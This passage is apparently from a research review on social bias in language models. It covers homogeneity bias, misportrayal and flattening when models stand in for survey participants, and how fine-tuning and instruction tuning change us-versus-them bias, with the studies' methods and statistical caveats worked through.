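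The scores aren't separate observations, because each text belongs to 499 pairs. If the model happens to write one story about a cook on a submarine, 499 scores fall together. A better approximation of the chance error in a prompt's average score, in standard deviations, is

$$\text{standard error} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from how typical a single text is. If $\rho$ were 10% (an invented figure), the standard error for 500 texts would be 0.028. Treating the 124,750 pairs as independent gives 0.0028, which is ten times too small. Lee and colleagues had run into this problem in trial runs, where 100 texts per prompt gave unstable results even though 100 texts already make 4,950 pairs.

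The racial gaps are large enough that they would still be clear after a tenfold correction. The small number of prompts is a bigger limitation. Another thousand stories about an Asian American woman would show more precisely how GPT-3.5 responds to that request, but not how it would respond if the user gave her a name or asked for a page instead of 30 words. The experiment used one template to request 13 kinds of text, and the analysis assumed that the gap was the same in all 13.

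### Hardship, cooking and privilege

The texts may have been alike because they shared a theme. Lee and colleagues sorted them by topic and found that hardship was the main topic of 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% of those about Asian Americans, 19% of those about Hispanic Americans and 4% of those about White Americans. This fits the finding in *Marked Personas* that models tend to call Black personas resilient.

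To remove the theme, the researchers repeated the prompts with an instruction not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity. This roughly halved the gaps for African and Asian Americans, to 0.15 and 0.16, but the gap for Hispanic Americans grew to 0.30. They also asked for stories about a chef preparing a special meal for a loved one, and the texts about all three minorities were still more alike than those about White Americans. Cooking isn't an ideal neutral subject, since a model may give every Hispanic chef the same few dishes. Both follow-ups used only 100 texts per prompt, which had given unstable results in the trial runs.

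Another of their checks is harder to reconcile with the main result, that the model wrote about White Americans with more variety. The five most common topics accounted for 70% of the texts about White Americans, 68% of those about African Americans, 57% for Asian Americans and 54% for Hispanic Americans. By this count, the texts about White Americans covered the narrowest range of topics, although the main result would lead one to expect a wider range. Lee and colleagues conclude that shared topics can't fully explain the bias, and suggest that similar meanings or sentence structures within a topic may contribute. Another possibility is that the embeddings measure something other than variety in what happens to people.

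The paper prints ten random pairs of stories about a White American man, and they don't look varied either. Of the 20 stories, 14 mention privilege or diversity. In one, a man watches the sunset from his porch and vows to be an ally in the fight for equality. Even the least similar pair has a cosine similarity of 0.81, so the measure detects small differences among texts that it scores as very similar.

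These stories also show that including the word "White" in a prompt strongly affects the text. Lee and colleagues argue that naming a group that usually goes unnamed should make the texts about it more uniform, so the real gap may be larger than the one they measured. This is plausible, and prompts for just "a man" and "a woman" would have tested it.

### A measure without embeddings

Lee and Lai (2024) suspected that the embeddings themselves could make texts seem more alike than they are. The encoder, the program that turns a text into an embedding, learned from much the same kind of writing as the language model. If that writing tends to describe Black Americans in similar terms, the encoder may place texts about them close together even when a reader would find the texts varied. Using several encoders helps only if they don't share this fault, and they probably learned from similar text.

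The two researchers therefore went back to the probability of differentiation, the measure of variety that Linville and colleagues had used on people. For two answers drawn at random, the chance that they differ is

$$P = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers of type $i$. Squaring a share gives the chance that both draws are of that type, so the sum of these squares is the chance that the two answers match. Suppose a model completes a sentence about where Brian is, and writes "at home" in 60% of runs, "at work" in 20% and "at the gym" in 20%. Then $P$ is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56. With five equally common answers, it would be 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.80. This calculation doesn't require an encoder.

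Lee and Lai had GPT-4 give a word or short expression in 18 everyday situations. They found no consistent racial gap in variety, and small, arbitrary changes to the prompt altered the results. They concluded that homogeneity bias was brittle and that the earlier finding might have come from the encoders.

The experiment doesn't fully support the second conclusion, because several things had changed besides the measure. The model was GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, names such as Brian had replaced labels such as "White American", and the answers were a word or two long instead of 30 words. Any of these changes could have made the gap disappear. A model might name equally varied places when asked where people of each race are on a Tuesday, and still write more similar life stories for some races than for others.

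Probability of differentiation also treats "flat" and "apartment" as no more alike than "flat" and "prison", a weakness that embeddings were meant to fix. It is useless for whole stories unless somebody first sorts them into types, because hardly any two stories are identical and every group would score close to 1.

The result about small changes to the prompt is a more serious problem for the original study. If trivial changes in wording can make the gap appear or disappear, half a million texts from one template would not establish how a model treats a group in general.

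### Faces instead of labels

*Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) again used embeddings, but with pictures of faces instead of labels or names. GPT-4o mini wrote fifty 50-word stories about the person in each of 60 computer-generated pictures. Each face came in two versions with the same features and expression, one that raters mostly saw as Black and one that they mostly saw as White.

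The experiment used ten settings, made up of five temperatures and five values of top p, which restricts the model to more likely words. It compared the stories by race and by gender at each setting, and the stories about Black people or women were more alike in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Labels such as "African American" therefore can't fully explain the racial gap.

The sizes of the gaps, however, differed greatly from those in the first study, where the racial gap for African Americans was about nine times the gender gap. With faces, the gender gap was at least 0.26 standard deviations in every setting, while the racial gap was as small as 0.05 in one. Either the two models differ a great deal or the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers indicate the group. In both cases, a figure such as 0.33 describes one experiment and isn't a good estimate of how biased language models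 are.

### Is the model surer of its words?

One explanation for homogeneity bias is that a model has fewer likely words to choose from when it writes about certain groups. In *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) tested this by recording the probabilities that models gave to the 20 most likely candidates at each position in a story. This approach also avoids encoders.

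They calculated the probability of differentiation for each position, along with two related measures:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^H$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when one word is certain and rises as the probability spreads more evenly across the possible words. Perplexity converts entropy into the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model's choice of word is as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

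GPT-4 Turbo gave slightly higher probability to the words it wrote about Black faces than about White faces, and about women's faces than about men's. The difference was tiny. In the comparison the paper highlights, perplexity, which is lower when the words are more probable, was 2.33 for one group and 2.38 for the other. Llama 3.2 showed a similar pattern, but it did not hold consistently in GPT-4o mini or Ovis1.6, and some differences went in the opposite direction.

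Four months later, a revised version of the paper reversed the conclusion and changed the title to match. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) reports homogeneity bias in five of six models, including GPT-4.1, then new. The effects, again measured with embeddings, were small. Differences in the uncertainty of the models' word choices did not explain the effects.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model's next word is, regardless of what the possible words mean. Suppose a model that has written "Maria became a" is equally likely to continue with "nurse" or "carer", while after "John became a" it is equally likely to continue with "pilot" or "thief". The perplexity is exactly 2 in both cases, yet the stories about John will be far more varied.

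The embedding result is harder to interpret because the models did not show lower uncertainty. Lower uncertainty would have been evidence of the bias that didn't depend on an encoder. So the pattern in five of six models could be real sameness like that in the Maria example, which word probabilities can't detect, or it could come from the encoder.

### Turning up the temperature

The obvious remedy for repetitive text is a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. In principle this could also reduce a gap between groups. Imagine that a model picks the plot of a story in a single draw. For group A, three plots have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, and for group B they have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of differentiation then changes with the temperature as follows:

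| Temperature | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Lowering the temperature widens the gap, and raising it nearly closes it. But models sample individual words rather than plots, so a higher temperature promotes an unlikely synonym for "nurse" as readily as an unlikely career for Maria. If the models' word probabilities aren't noticeably more concentrated when they write about Black people or women, spreading out the probabilities for every word doesn't address the cause of the gap.

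Lee's experiment with faces supports this. The racial gap shrank as the temperature rose, but the gender gap grew until the temperature reached 1.5 and was still there at 2.0. At 2.0 the racial gap reversed, and stories about White people were more alike by 0.057 standard deviations. This reversal is probably not a success, because stories about all four groups grew more varied up to 1.5 but became more alike at 2.0, when more randomness should have made them more varied still.

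One possible reason is that the stories had turned into gibberish, and an encoder may represent different pieces of gibberish as similar. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), GPT-4 already produced nonsense at a temperature of 1.4.

A strong preference can also persist when a lot of randomness is added. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o chose 7 about 40% of the time when asked for a random digit, even at a temperature of 1.5. If the other nine digits were equally likely, the temperature formula implies that 7 would still come up about 30% of the time at 2.0, three times as often as in a fair draw. A model with a similarly strong preference for one story about a group would keep producing that story at any temperature that leaves the text readable.

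### Models repeat themselves about everything

Some of the sameness in models' text has nothing to do with groups. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They put 100 of them to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. One request was for a metaphor about time, and the 1,250 answers from 25 models fell into two main clusters, the larger describing time as a river and the smaller as a weaver.

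Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". At a temperature of 2.0, with a method that filters out the most unlikely words to keep the text coherent, 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

The similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for randomly paired answers is a poor baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because those pairs mostly answered different requests. Any two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. A better baseline is how alike people's answers to the same request are. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares stories from a Reddit forum, where members write to a shared prompt, with stories that models wrote from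 the same prompts. The human stories were consistently less alike. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a forum has many authors and a model is in some sense one, but stories by different models were also more alike than the human ones. Neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid made the models' stories much more varied.

This general sameness may contribute to a gap between groups. Rios-Sialer describes mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on the most common patterns in its training data and weakens, distorts or drops the rest. In the example with three plots, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced variety in both groups, but far more in group B, which had less to begin with. Training that favours the most common patterns could have the same effect. If web text already contains a narrower range of stories about some groups, a model could exaggerate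 the difference without treating those groups specially.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* uses the term "erasure" for cases where the majority crowds other groups out of the text. The experiments on homogeneity bias can't detect erasure because their prompts or pictures guarantee that every group appears.

### What remains of the gap

Newer research has mostly measured sameness in general rather than compared groups. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT models identities such as "You are a Republican" and found less variety in their answers than in people's across five social domains. Giving the models more detail about individual people did not remove the difference. Because the experiment compared models with humans, it does not show whether models reduce variety more for some groups than for others. Neither this experiment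 nor the one with Reddit stories repeats the comparison between groups on 2026 models.

The evidence for homogeneity bias therefore still comes mainly from the embedding experiments of 2024 and 2025. The bias appeared in several models, and when groups were identified by faces as well as by labels, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Models' short texts about Black Americans probably tend to be somewhat more alike than their texts about White Americans. The evidence also suggests that texts about women are more alike than texts about men, but it is less consistent, since the gender gap went from almost nothing to larger than the racial gap when the method changed. The size and cause of both gaps are unknown, as is whether they extend to longer texts.

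The difference, a third of a standard deviation, may also be too small for readers to notice. Lee and colleagues looked at sample pairs, but they did so to check that high-scoring ones really were alike. An inexpensive experiment could address both whether readers notice the difference and the doubts about encoders. Researchers could blank out the names and labels, show people two pairs of texts and ask which pair is more alike. If readers also picked the pairs about Black Americans more often, the encoders could not be the cause of the difference.

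## Comparisons with what members of the group say themselves

A model that makes a queer character talk about identity, or writes similar stories about many Black Americans, could be describing people accurately. Comparing generated texts about two groups shows whether the model treats them differently, but not whether either portrayal is accurate. To find that out, researchers have to ask members of the groups the same questions they ask the model.

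In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared language models' answers with those of 3,200 people. Some companies already sell simulated people for surveys and product tests, and the researchers looked for two faults in such substitutes. *Misportrayal* means that a model asked to speak as a member of a group answers as outsiders imagine members would, rather than as members do. *Flattening* means that the model's answers vary less than the members' own.

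### Members, outsiders and models

The experiment covered 16 identities: Black, White and Asian people; men, women and non-binary people; Black and White men and women; three generations; and people with impaired vision, with ADD or ADHD, or with no disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

Everyone wrote free answers to questions of three kinds:

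- what it is like to be, say, a woman in American society today;
- opinions on two political topics, such as immigration and gun regulation, on which the groups being compared tend to differ;
- annotation tasks, in which people judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote complaints in a positive way (only for the identities based on race alone or gender alone).

Four models from 2023 were prompted to speak from the perspective of, for example, "a Black woman living in America", and answered the same questions 100 times for each identity. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, an open model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training text.

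To detect misportrayal, the researchers deleted the identity words and turned every answer into an embedding. For each of a model's answers, they then found the closest answer by a member and the closest by an outsider. If $m$ is the model's answer and $h$ a human one, the comparison comes down to

$$s = \min_{h \in \text{members}} \bigl(1 - \cos(m, h)\bigr) \; - \min_{h \in \text{outsiders}} \bigl(1 - \cos(m, h)\bigr)$$

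Suppose the closest member is at a distance of 0.30 and the closest outsider at 0.22. Then $s$ is 0.08, and the model sounds more like an outsider. If the average of $s$ over the 100 answers is reliably above zero, this counts as misportrayal.

Looking for the closest answer makes sense because members disagree. An answer that matches two or three of them is one a member might give, even if it is far from what the other 97 wrote. The researchers used five other measures: the average distance between embeddings, two measures of shared words, and two that rated each answer on a five-point scale, for example by how hard it made life in the group sound.

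### Why a model might sound like an outsider

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expected models to misportray groups partly because web pages rarely show who wrote them. A blind woman who posts her opinion on immigration has no particular reason to mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her post how blind people talk about immigration. The phrase "a blind person" mostly occurs in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. A model that has to speak as a blind person will draw on that text.

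One model wrote an answer about immigration in the voice of a person with impaired vision. The answer opened with regret at not being able to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", though hardly anyone, blind or sighted, forms an opinion on immigration by looking at the border.

The results below are counts of how often a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'. Each question had 24 comparisons, one for each of six measures on each of four models.

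| Persona | Life as a member (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models' answers for members of Generation Z (27) and women (26) were also closer to the outsiders' answers more than half the time. If there were no real differences, chance would produce such a result about one time in 40. But the six measures all analyse the same answers, so the 23 results out of 24 are not independent of one another. The counts also show only how consistently the models leaned towards the outsiders, not by how much.

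The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal. Telling a model that it was Black or Asian hardly changed whether it labeled a message offensive. Members of these groups and outsiders also labeled messages similarly, so there was almost no difference between them to misportray.

### White people, as others see them

On the question about life as a member of the group, the models misportrayed White people more consistently than anyone else, which counts against the view that models set apart only marginalised groups. Most audits couldn't have found this because they use White people as the standard for comparison. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White people seldom mention being White, so text that does mention it comes disproportionately from others. Text about non-binary people and people with impaired vision also comes disproportionately from others, but because people outside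 those groups discuss them so much.

If this is right, whether a model misportrays a group depends on who names that group in writing, and a high-status group is no less likely to be misportrayed than any other once a prompt names it. This would also explain why GPT-3.5's stories about "a White American man" repeatedly mentioned privilege and allyship.

In the table, though, White personas sounded like outsiders mainly when the question was about being White. When it was about healthcare or criminal justice, the share fell from 96% to 31%. For non-binary people it was still 67%, and for people with impaired vision 56%, even though these subjects have little to do with the outsider's idea of either group. Over both kinds of question, non-binary people were closer to the outsiders in 48 of 72 comparisons, people with impaired vision in 45, and White people in 38. White people are also portrayed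 as outsiders see them only if someone types the word "White", which users rarely need to do.

The consequences also differ by group. The researchers point to a history of other people speaking for disabled people, including studies that blindfolded sighted participants instead of recruiting blind ones. White people in America have no comparable history.

### How firm the result is

The models may have been exaggerating how hard life in a group is, rather than imitating outsiders. On the questions about race, outsiders thought that life in a group was harder than its members did, and the models made it sound harder still. Suppose that members put the difficulty at 2 out of 5, outsiders at 3 and a model at 4. The model's answer is closer to the outsiders' than to the members', but it is higher than both. GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women.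 Part of this could come from the scoring, since people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models'.

For many identities, members and outsiders didn't differ significantly from each other. They differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, but neither is among the personas that the models misportrayed most consistently.

One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that up to eight per set were written by a language model. The researcher flagged eight answers from outsiders writing as women and none from women themselves. For non-binary people, the counts were six from outsiders and two from members. An answer that an outsider pasted from ChatGPT would closely match GPT-4's, so even a few could make a model look like an outsider when the measure uses only the closest answer. This can't fully explain the results for non-binary people, because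 only two of the six measures use closest answers, and those two account for at most 8 of the 16 positive results.

All the participants were people in the United States who take surveys on the website Prolific, so the study included only group members who are online and willing to write about themselves for $12 an hour. There is a little evidence from other countries. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) put culturally specific questions to people in Bangladesh and to model-generated personas, and every model did much worse than the people.

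### A narrower range of answers

Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than group members did, on every question and by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models kept writing about people ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group used the same ones. One participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

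The true gap may be larger, again because of participants who used chatbots. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), answers to a survey question about drones had an average similarity of 0.535 when a language model wrote them and 0.347 when people did. A few model-written answers in the human sample would make people seem more uniform than they are.

Flattening affected nearly every group, so it doesn't by itself show that models set some groups apart. It is still a serious fault when models substitute for survey participants, because researchers usually recruit many people to hear a range of opinions.

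### Names, temperature and star signs

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried two remedies. In one, they replaced labels such as "Black men" with names such as Darnell Pierre, Imani Pierre, Emily Miller and Jake Cook. Web pages often give an author's name but seldom the author's race, so a model might have learned more about how people called Darnell write than about how "Black men" write. Using names usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those that members of these groups gave, though a gap remained, and it failed in some cases, such as for Black men with Llama 2. It helped less for White men and women.

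The remedy therefore helps least with the groups that need it most. No surname signals that someone is blind or non-binary. Names can also suggest the wrong background. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested surnames on newer models, and one surname common among Black Americans produced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris".

The other remedy was to raise the temperature, which was supposed to reduce flattening. GPT-4 matched people's variety on only one of four measures, the share of unusual words and phrases, and only at a temperature of 1.4. At that setting it was writing gibberish, which scores high on this measure because it contains many unusual words.

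Some researchers give models demographic identities for a different reason, to get a wider range of ideas when they test a product. The study found that random personal details (such as having a cat named George), Myers-Briggs personality types or star signs gave at least as wide a range as race, gender, age or disability. Using these also avoids suggesting that race or gender determines what a person thinks. When answering as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened replies to a friend with "Hey sis" and "Oh, honey", and when answering as a White man, with "Hey buddy".

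### "Algorithmic othering"

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, coined the term *algorithmic othering* for portrayals that make minorities highly visible but less authentic. They based the term on the informal "not one of us" definition of othering. Their experiment compared real people with simulated versions of them.

The researchers asked 141 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", and removed 15 people whose answers a detection program flagged as AI-written. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then each answered as the remaining 126 people, with four levels of detail about each person, from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, job, birthplace and relationship status. This made 126 × 3 × 4 = 1,512 personas.

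One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She wrote about her five children, her damaged immune system and her volunteer work helping patients and young people. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote "one of my most defining traits is resilience" and described being the only woman and person of colour in the room. Both accounts mention hardship, but only in the model's text does it come from her race and sex.

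The researchers applied the log-odds method from *Marked Personas* to both sets of texts. Some of the distinctive words were:

| Group | Written by models | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | analytical, career, tech, friendly |
| Native American | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | helping, business, festival, morals |
| Asian | immigrant, parents, kimchi, heritage | math, anime, student, games |
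| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | science, god, design, freedom |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, children |

The lists of people's words are less reliable than they look, because each group had only 21 to 28 participants and one person could have put "anime" on the list. But words for race or ancestry are almost absent from what people wrote, while they dominate what the models wrote about everyone except White people. The prompts can explain some of this difference, since they told the model its race and the survey didn't begin by telling participants theirs. That doesn't explain why race still stood out when the prompt also gave an age and a job.

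The models were also more cheerful than the people. On a scale from −1 to 1, one of the two programs that scored sentiment gave these averages:

| Group | Models | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Native American | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| White | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Asian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias" and say it is strongest for minorities. That holds for Hispanic and Black people, but the gap for Asian people is less than half the gap for White people. These models seem to flatter people in general, and some minorities more than others.

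*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found the same cheerfulness about disability. Models that posed as disabled users wrote posts that moved from challenge through growth to acceptance, while many real posts were about exhaustion and frustration. GPT-4o mini, posing as a blind user, wrote of being "a proud member of the blind community". A real post included the sentence "Growing up, I hated every blind person I went to school with."

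The most useful result in the 2026 version of *A Tale of Two Identities* concerns variety. It bears directly on whether a gap between groups in generated text reflects a real one. These are the diversity scores when the prompt gave only a race:

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| Native American | 1.10 | 1.91 |

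People of every race were about equally varied, but the models gave White personas much more variety than the others. The gap between groups in this comparison therefore came from the models. This supports the earlier evidence for homogeneity bias, which lacked a human baseline.

The reported diversity scores are higher than the paper's definition allows. The paper defines diversity as the average of $1 - \cos$ over all pairs of texts, which can't be much above 1 for a group of 20 or more. The researchers must have rescaled the scores somehow, so only the ranking means much. Unsurprisingly, 22 answers to the same bare prompt are more alike than answers from 22 people with different jobs. That affects the comparison between models and people, but not the one between White and Native American personas, whose prompts were equally bare.

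The survey gave participants 30 minutes to write at least 500 words on each of six questions, or 100 words a minute. Few people can type that fast, even without stopping to think about their answers. The researchers treat the participants' plain vocabulary as a sign of authenticity, but it may be partly due to haste.

### The commonest opinion in every group

Surveys avoid some of these problems because their answers come from large samples and need no embeddings. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) used the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. "Das Man" is Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in phrases like "what they say".

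The researchers divided about 6,500 respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each subgroup, and read off the probability the model gave to each option. They then counted the subgroups in which one answer had more than 95% of the total:

| | Abortion | Immigration |
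|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

By this count, the smallest Llama, at 30% on abortion, was no more uniform than the survey. But the survey figures exaggerate how much people agree, because the subgroups averaged only 16 respondents. In a group that small, only complete agreement can exceed 95%, and a subgroup of one person always counts as complete agreement. The real difference between people and models is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

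Li and colleagues explain the uniformity with a short proof. If a share $p_i$ of a group holds opinion $i$, and a model gives that opinion with probability $q_i$, the chance that the model matches a random member is

$$U = \sum_i p_i q_i \le p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of the commonest opinion. The model reaches this maximum by always giving that opinion. If a group splits 60 to 40, a model that reproduces the split will match a random member 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), and one that always sides with the majority will do so 60% of the time.

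The proof is correct, but it doesn't describe how developers first train a model. That stage penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what a person wrote. If people's answers split 60 to 40, a model that predicts 60 to 40 has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives the majority answer a probability of 99% has a penalty of 1.85, so the best strategy is to reproduce the split. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also blame this stage for flattening, and the same objection applies to them. Later training, which rewards a model for giving a single preferred answer, seems a likelier cause. Neither study tested a base model, which has not had this later training, and doing so would have helped to settle the question.

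Adding details to a persona could also make GPT-4's answers inconsistent. When the persona specified only sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one. When religion was added, its most common answer across all subgroups was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest, or to save the woman's life. In a real survey, dividing the same respondents into smaller subgroups doesn't change the overall result. GPT-4 apparently gave believers the opinion that people associate with their religion, which many real believers don't hold.

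The survey test in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found the same excessive certainty in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, which gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. The model was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but its answers were distributed less like the group's real answers than random answers would have been. In OLMo 2 7B, the model that did best, Black personas matched real respondents most closely and White personas least closely.

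### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, but recent surveys show similar problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested two Claude models and a larger Llama, among others, and found that demographic traits determined the models' answers much more than they determine people's. It presents this as the opposite of flattening, by which it means blurring the differences *between* groups. Flattening *within* groups would actually produce it. The share of all variation that group membership explains is

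$$\eta^2 = \frac{B}{B + W}$$

where $B$ is the variation between groups and $W$ the variation within them. Suppose that $B$ is 1 and $W$ is 9, so that party membership explains 10% of people's answers. If a model gets each party's average exactly right but shrinks the spread within parties to 41% of its real size, $W$ falls to about 1.5 and party explains 40%. The model then looks as though it believes in stereotypes, although it hasn't moved the parties any further apart.

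The 41% figure comes from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which measured it for GPT-6.1-Sol on one American survey. The spread within parties was about 60% of the human level for Gemma 4 and between 83% and 91% for a Qwen model of similar size, so newer models differ a lot in how much they flatten differences within a party. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

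Much of the trouble may come from describing a person only by demographic traits. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated participants in a survey of older Europeans, and the simulated answers varied more when the model also received some of the real participant's answers.

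## Experiments that change the model or the prompt

If web text taught language models to favour "us" over "them", changing the text a model learns from should change the bias. Hu and colleagues tested this in a second study with 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats, then again had it complete "We are" and "They are".

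Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "they" than after "we" (82% in the preprint). Afterwards they were 550% higher. Hu and colleagues describe the models as roughly five times more hostile, though the odds ratio grew about 3.6 times, from 1.83 to 6.50. If 10% of "we" sentences were negative both times, the share of negative "they" sentences would have risen from 17% to 42%. A GPT-2 trained on Republican tweets wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and one trained on Democratic tweets wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters". Even the BLOOMZ models, which had shown no hostility in the first study, showed it after fine-tuning.

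The odds of a positive sentence had been 86% higher after "we" than after "they", and this rose to 361%. The gap grew because positive sentences became rarer after both words, especially after "they". This measure of "ingroup solidarity" can therefore rise even when a model writes less warmly about the ingroup.

### Removing sentences from the training data

To find out which tweets mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 seven times. One run used all the tweets. The others left out half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Leaving out half changed little, and leaving out all of one kind reduced the bias more. Leaving out all of both kinds returned the bias to its original level or below, and favouritism almost disappeared.

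Hu and colleagues sorted the tweets with one sentiment program and scored the models' sentences with another, so the results can't simply come from training on the scoring program's own classifications. But none of the seven runs left out an equal number of other sentences to test whether training on fewer partisan tweets has a similar effect. According to their preprint, the run without either kind of sentence also removed GPT-2's general tendency to write positively. The gap between "us" and "them" may therefore have closed partly because the model wrote less positively about everyone.

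This is good evidence that text can cause the bias, but weaker evidence about where the bias originally came from. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models because training from scratch on filtered text would have cost too much. The tweets were the last thing these models learned from, and they all came from one source where people often quarrel. In the first stage of training, the same tweets would be mixed with recipes, manuals and company websites. The smaller gap that models pick up at that stage could have a different cause, such as companies promoting themselves.

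Prama and colleagues' test of OLMoE, a small open model whose developers have published its training data, bears on the first stage. GPT-4.1 scored OLMoE's sentences for bias at 20.0 after "we" and 12.7 after "they", while the larger models in the same study scored between 45 and 85. Prama and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of social media in OLMoE's training data. That is possible, but the data includes a general collection of web pages, and OLMoE differs from the five larger models in many other ways.

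### What instruction tuning changes

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, Hu and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, such as BLOOM with BLOOMZ and Pythia with Dolly 2.0. The tuned models showed significantly less hostility, but not significantly less favouritism.

In a second comparison, both biases were lower in models tuned on people's preferences between answers, such as Llama 2 Chat, than in the base models. This result is harder to interpret because the preference-tuned models again needed a different prompt from the base models, and one pair, Mixtral and OpenChat 3.5, isn't matched for size.

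The first comparison may mean that tuning turns open derogation into polite distancing. Developers discourage insults, so negative sentences about "them" become rarer. Sentences like "We are a wonderful team" draw no objection, so favouritism survives, and the habit of treating some people as outsiders might survive too. The flattering portraits in *Marked Personas* would fit this account. It is only a hypothesis, because Hu and colleagues measured sentiment, not distance. To test it, researchers could give matched base and tuned models the same prompts about named groups, and count both the insults and the unprompted remarks about heritage or diversity.

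The evidence from Chinese models is mixed. In the 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues, base models showed more hostility than favouritism, while most tuned models showed similar, modest amounts of both, with odds ratios around 1.4. That fits the hypothesis that tuning mainly makes models polite. The persistent gap in toxicity in their 2026 published version does not fit, because tuning of that kind should have removed toxicity first.

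In the same preprint, Liu and colleagues put 240 Chinese social groups into prompts of the form "As old men, we are" and into matching prompts with "they". In most categories the text was more favourable after "we", as usual, but for ethnic groups it was more favourable after "they". They suggest that safety training had tempered what the model wrote about sensitive groups. This is hard to tell, because they describe the model, Qwen3-8B, as a base model in one place and as instruction-tuned in another.

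Later training can also widen differences between groups. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a study from Meta. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that a second program, the reward model, scores highly. The answers improved overall, but the differences in quality between demographic groups grew.

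The reward model may explain part of this. It scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person, and the advantage was larger for answers that the language model had written for those people. The usual method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't check whether a woman and a man who ask the same question get equally good advice.

### Training a model to be neutral

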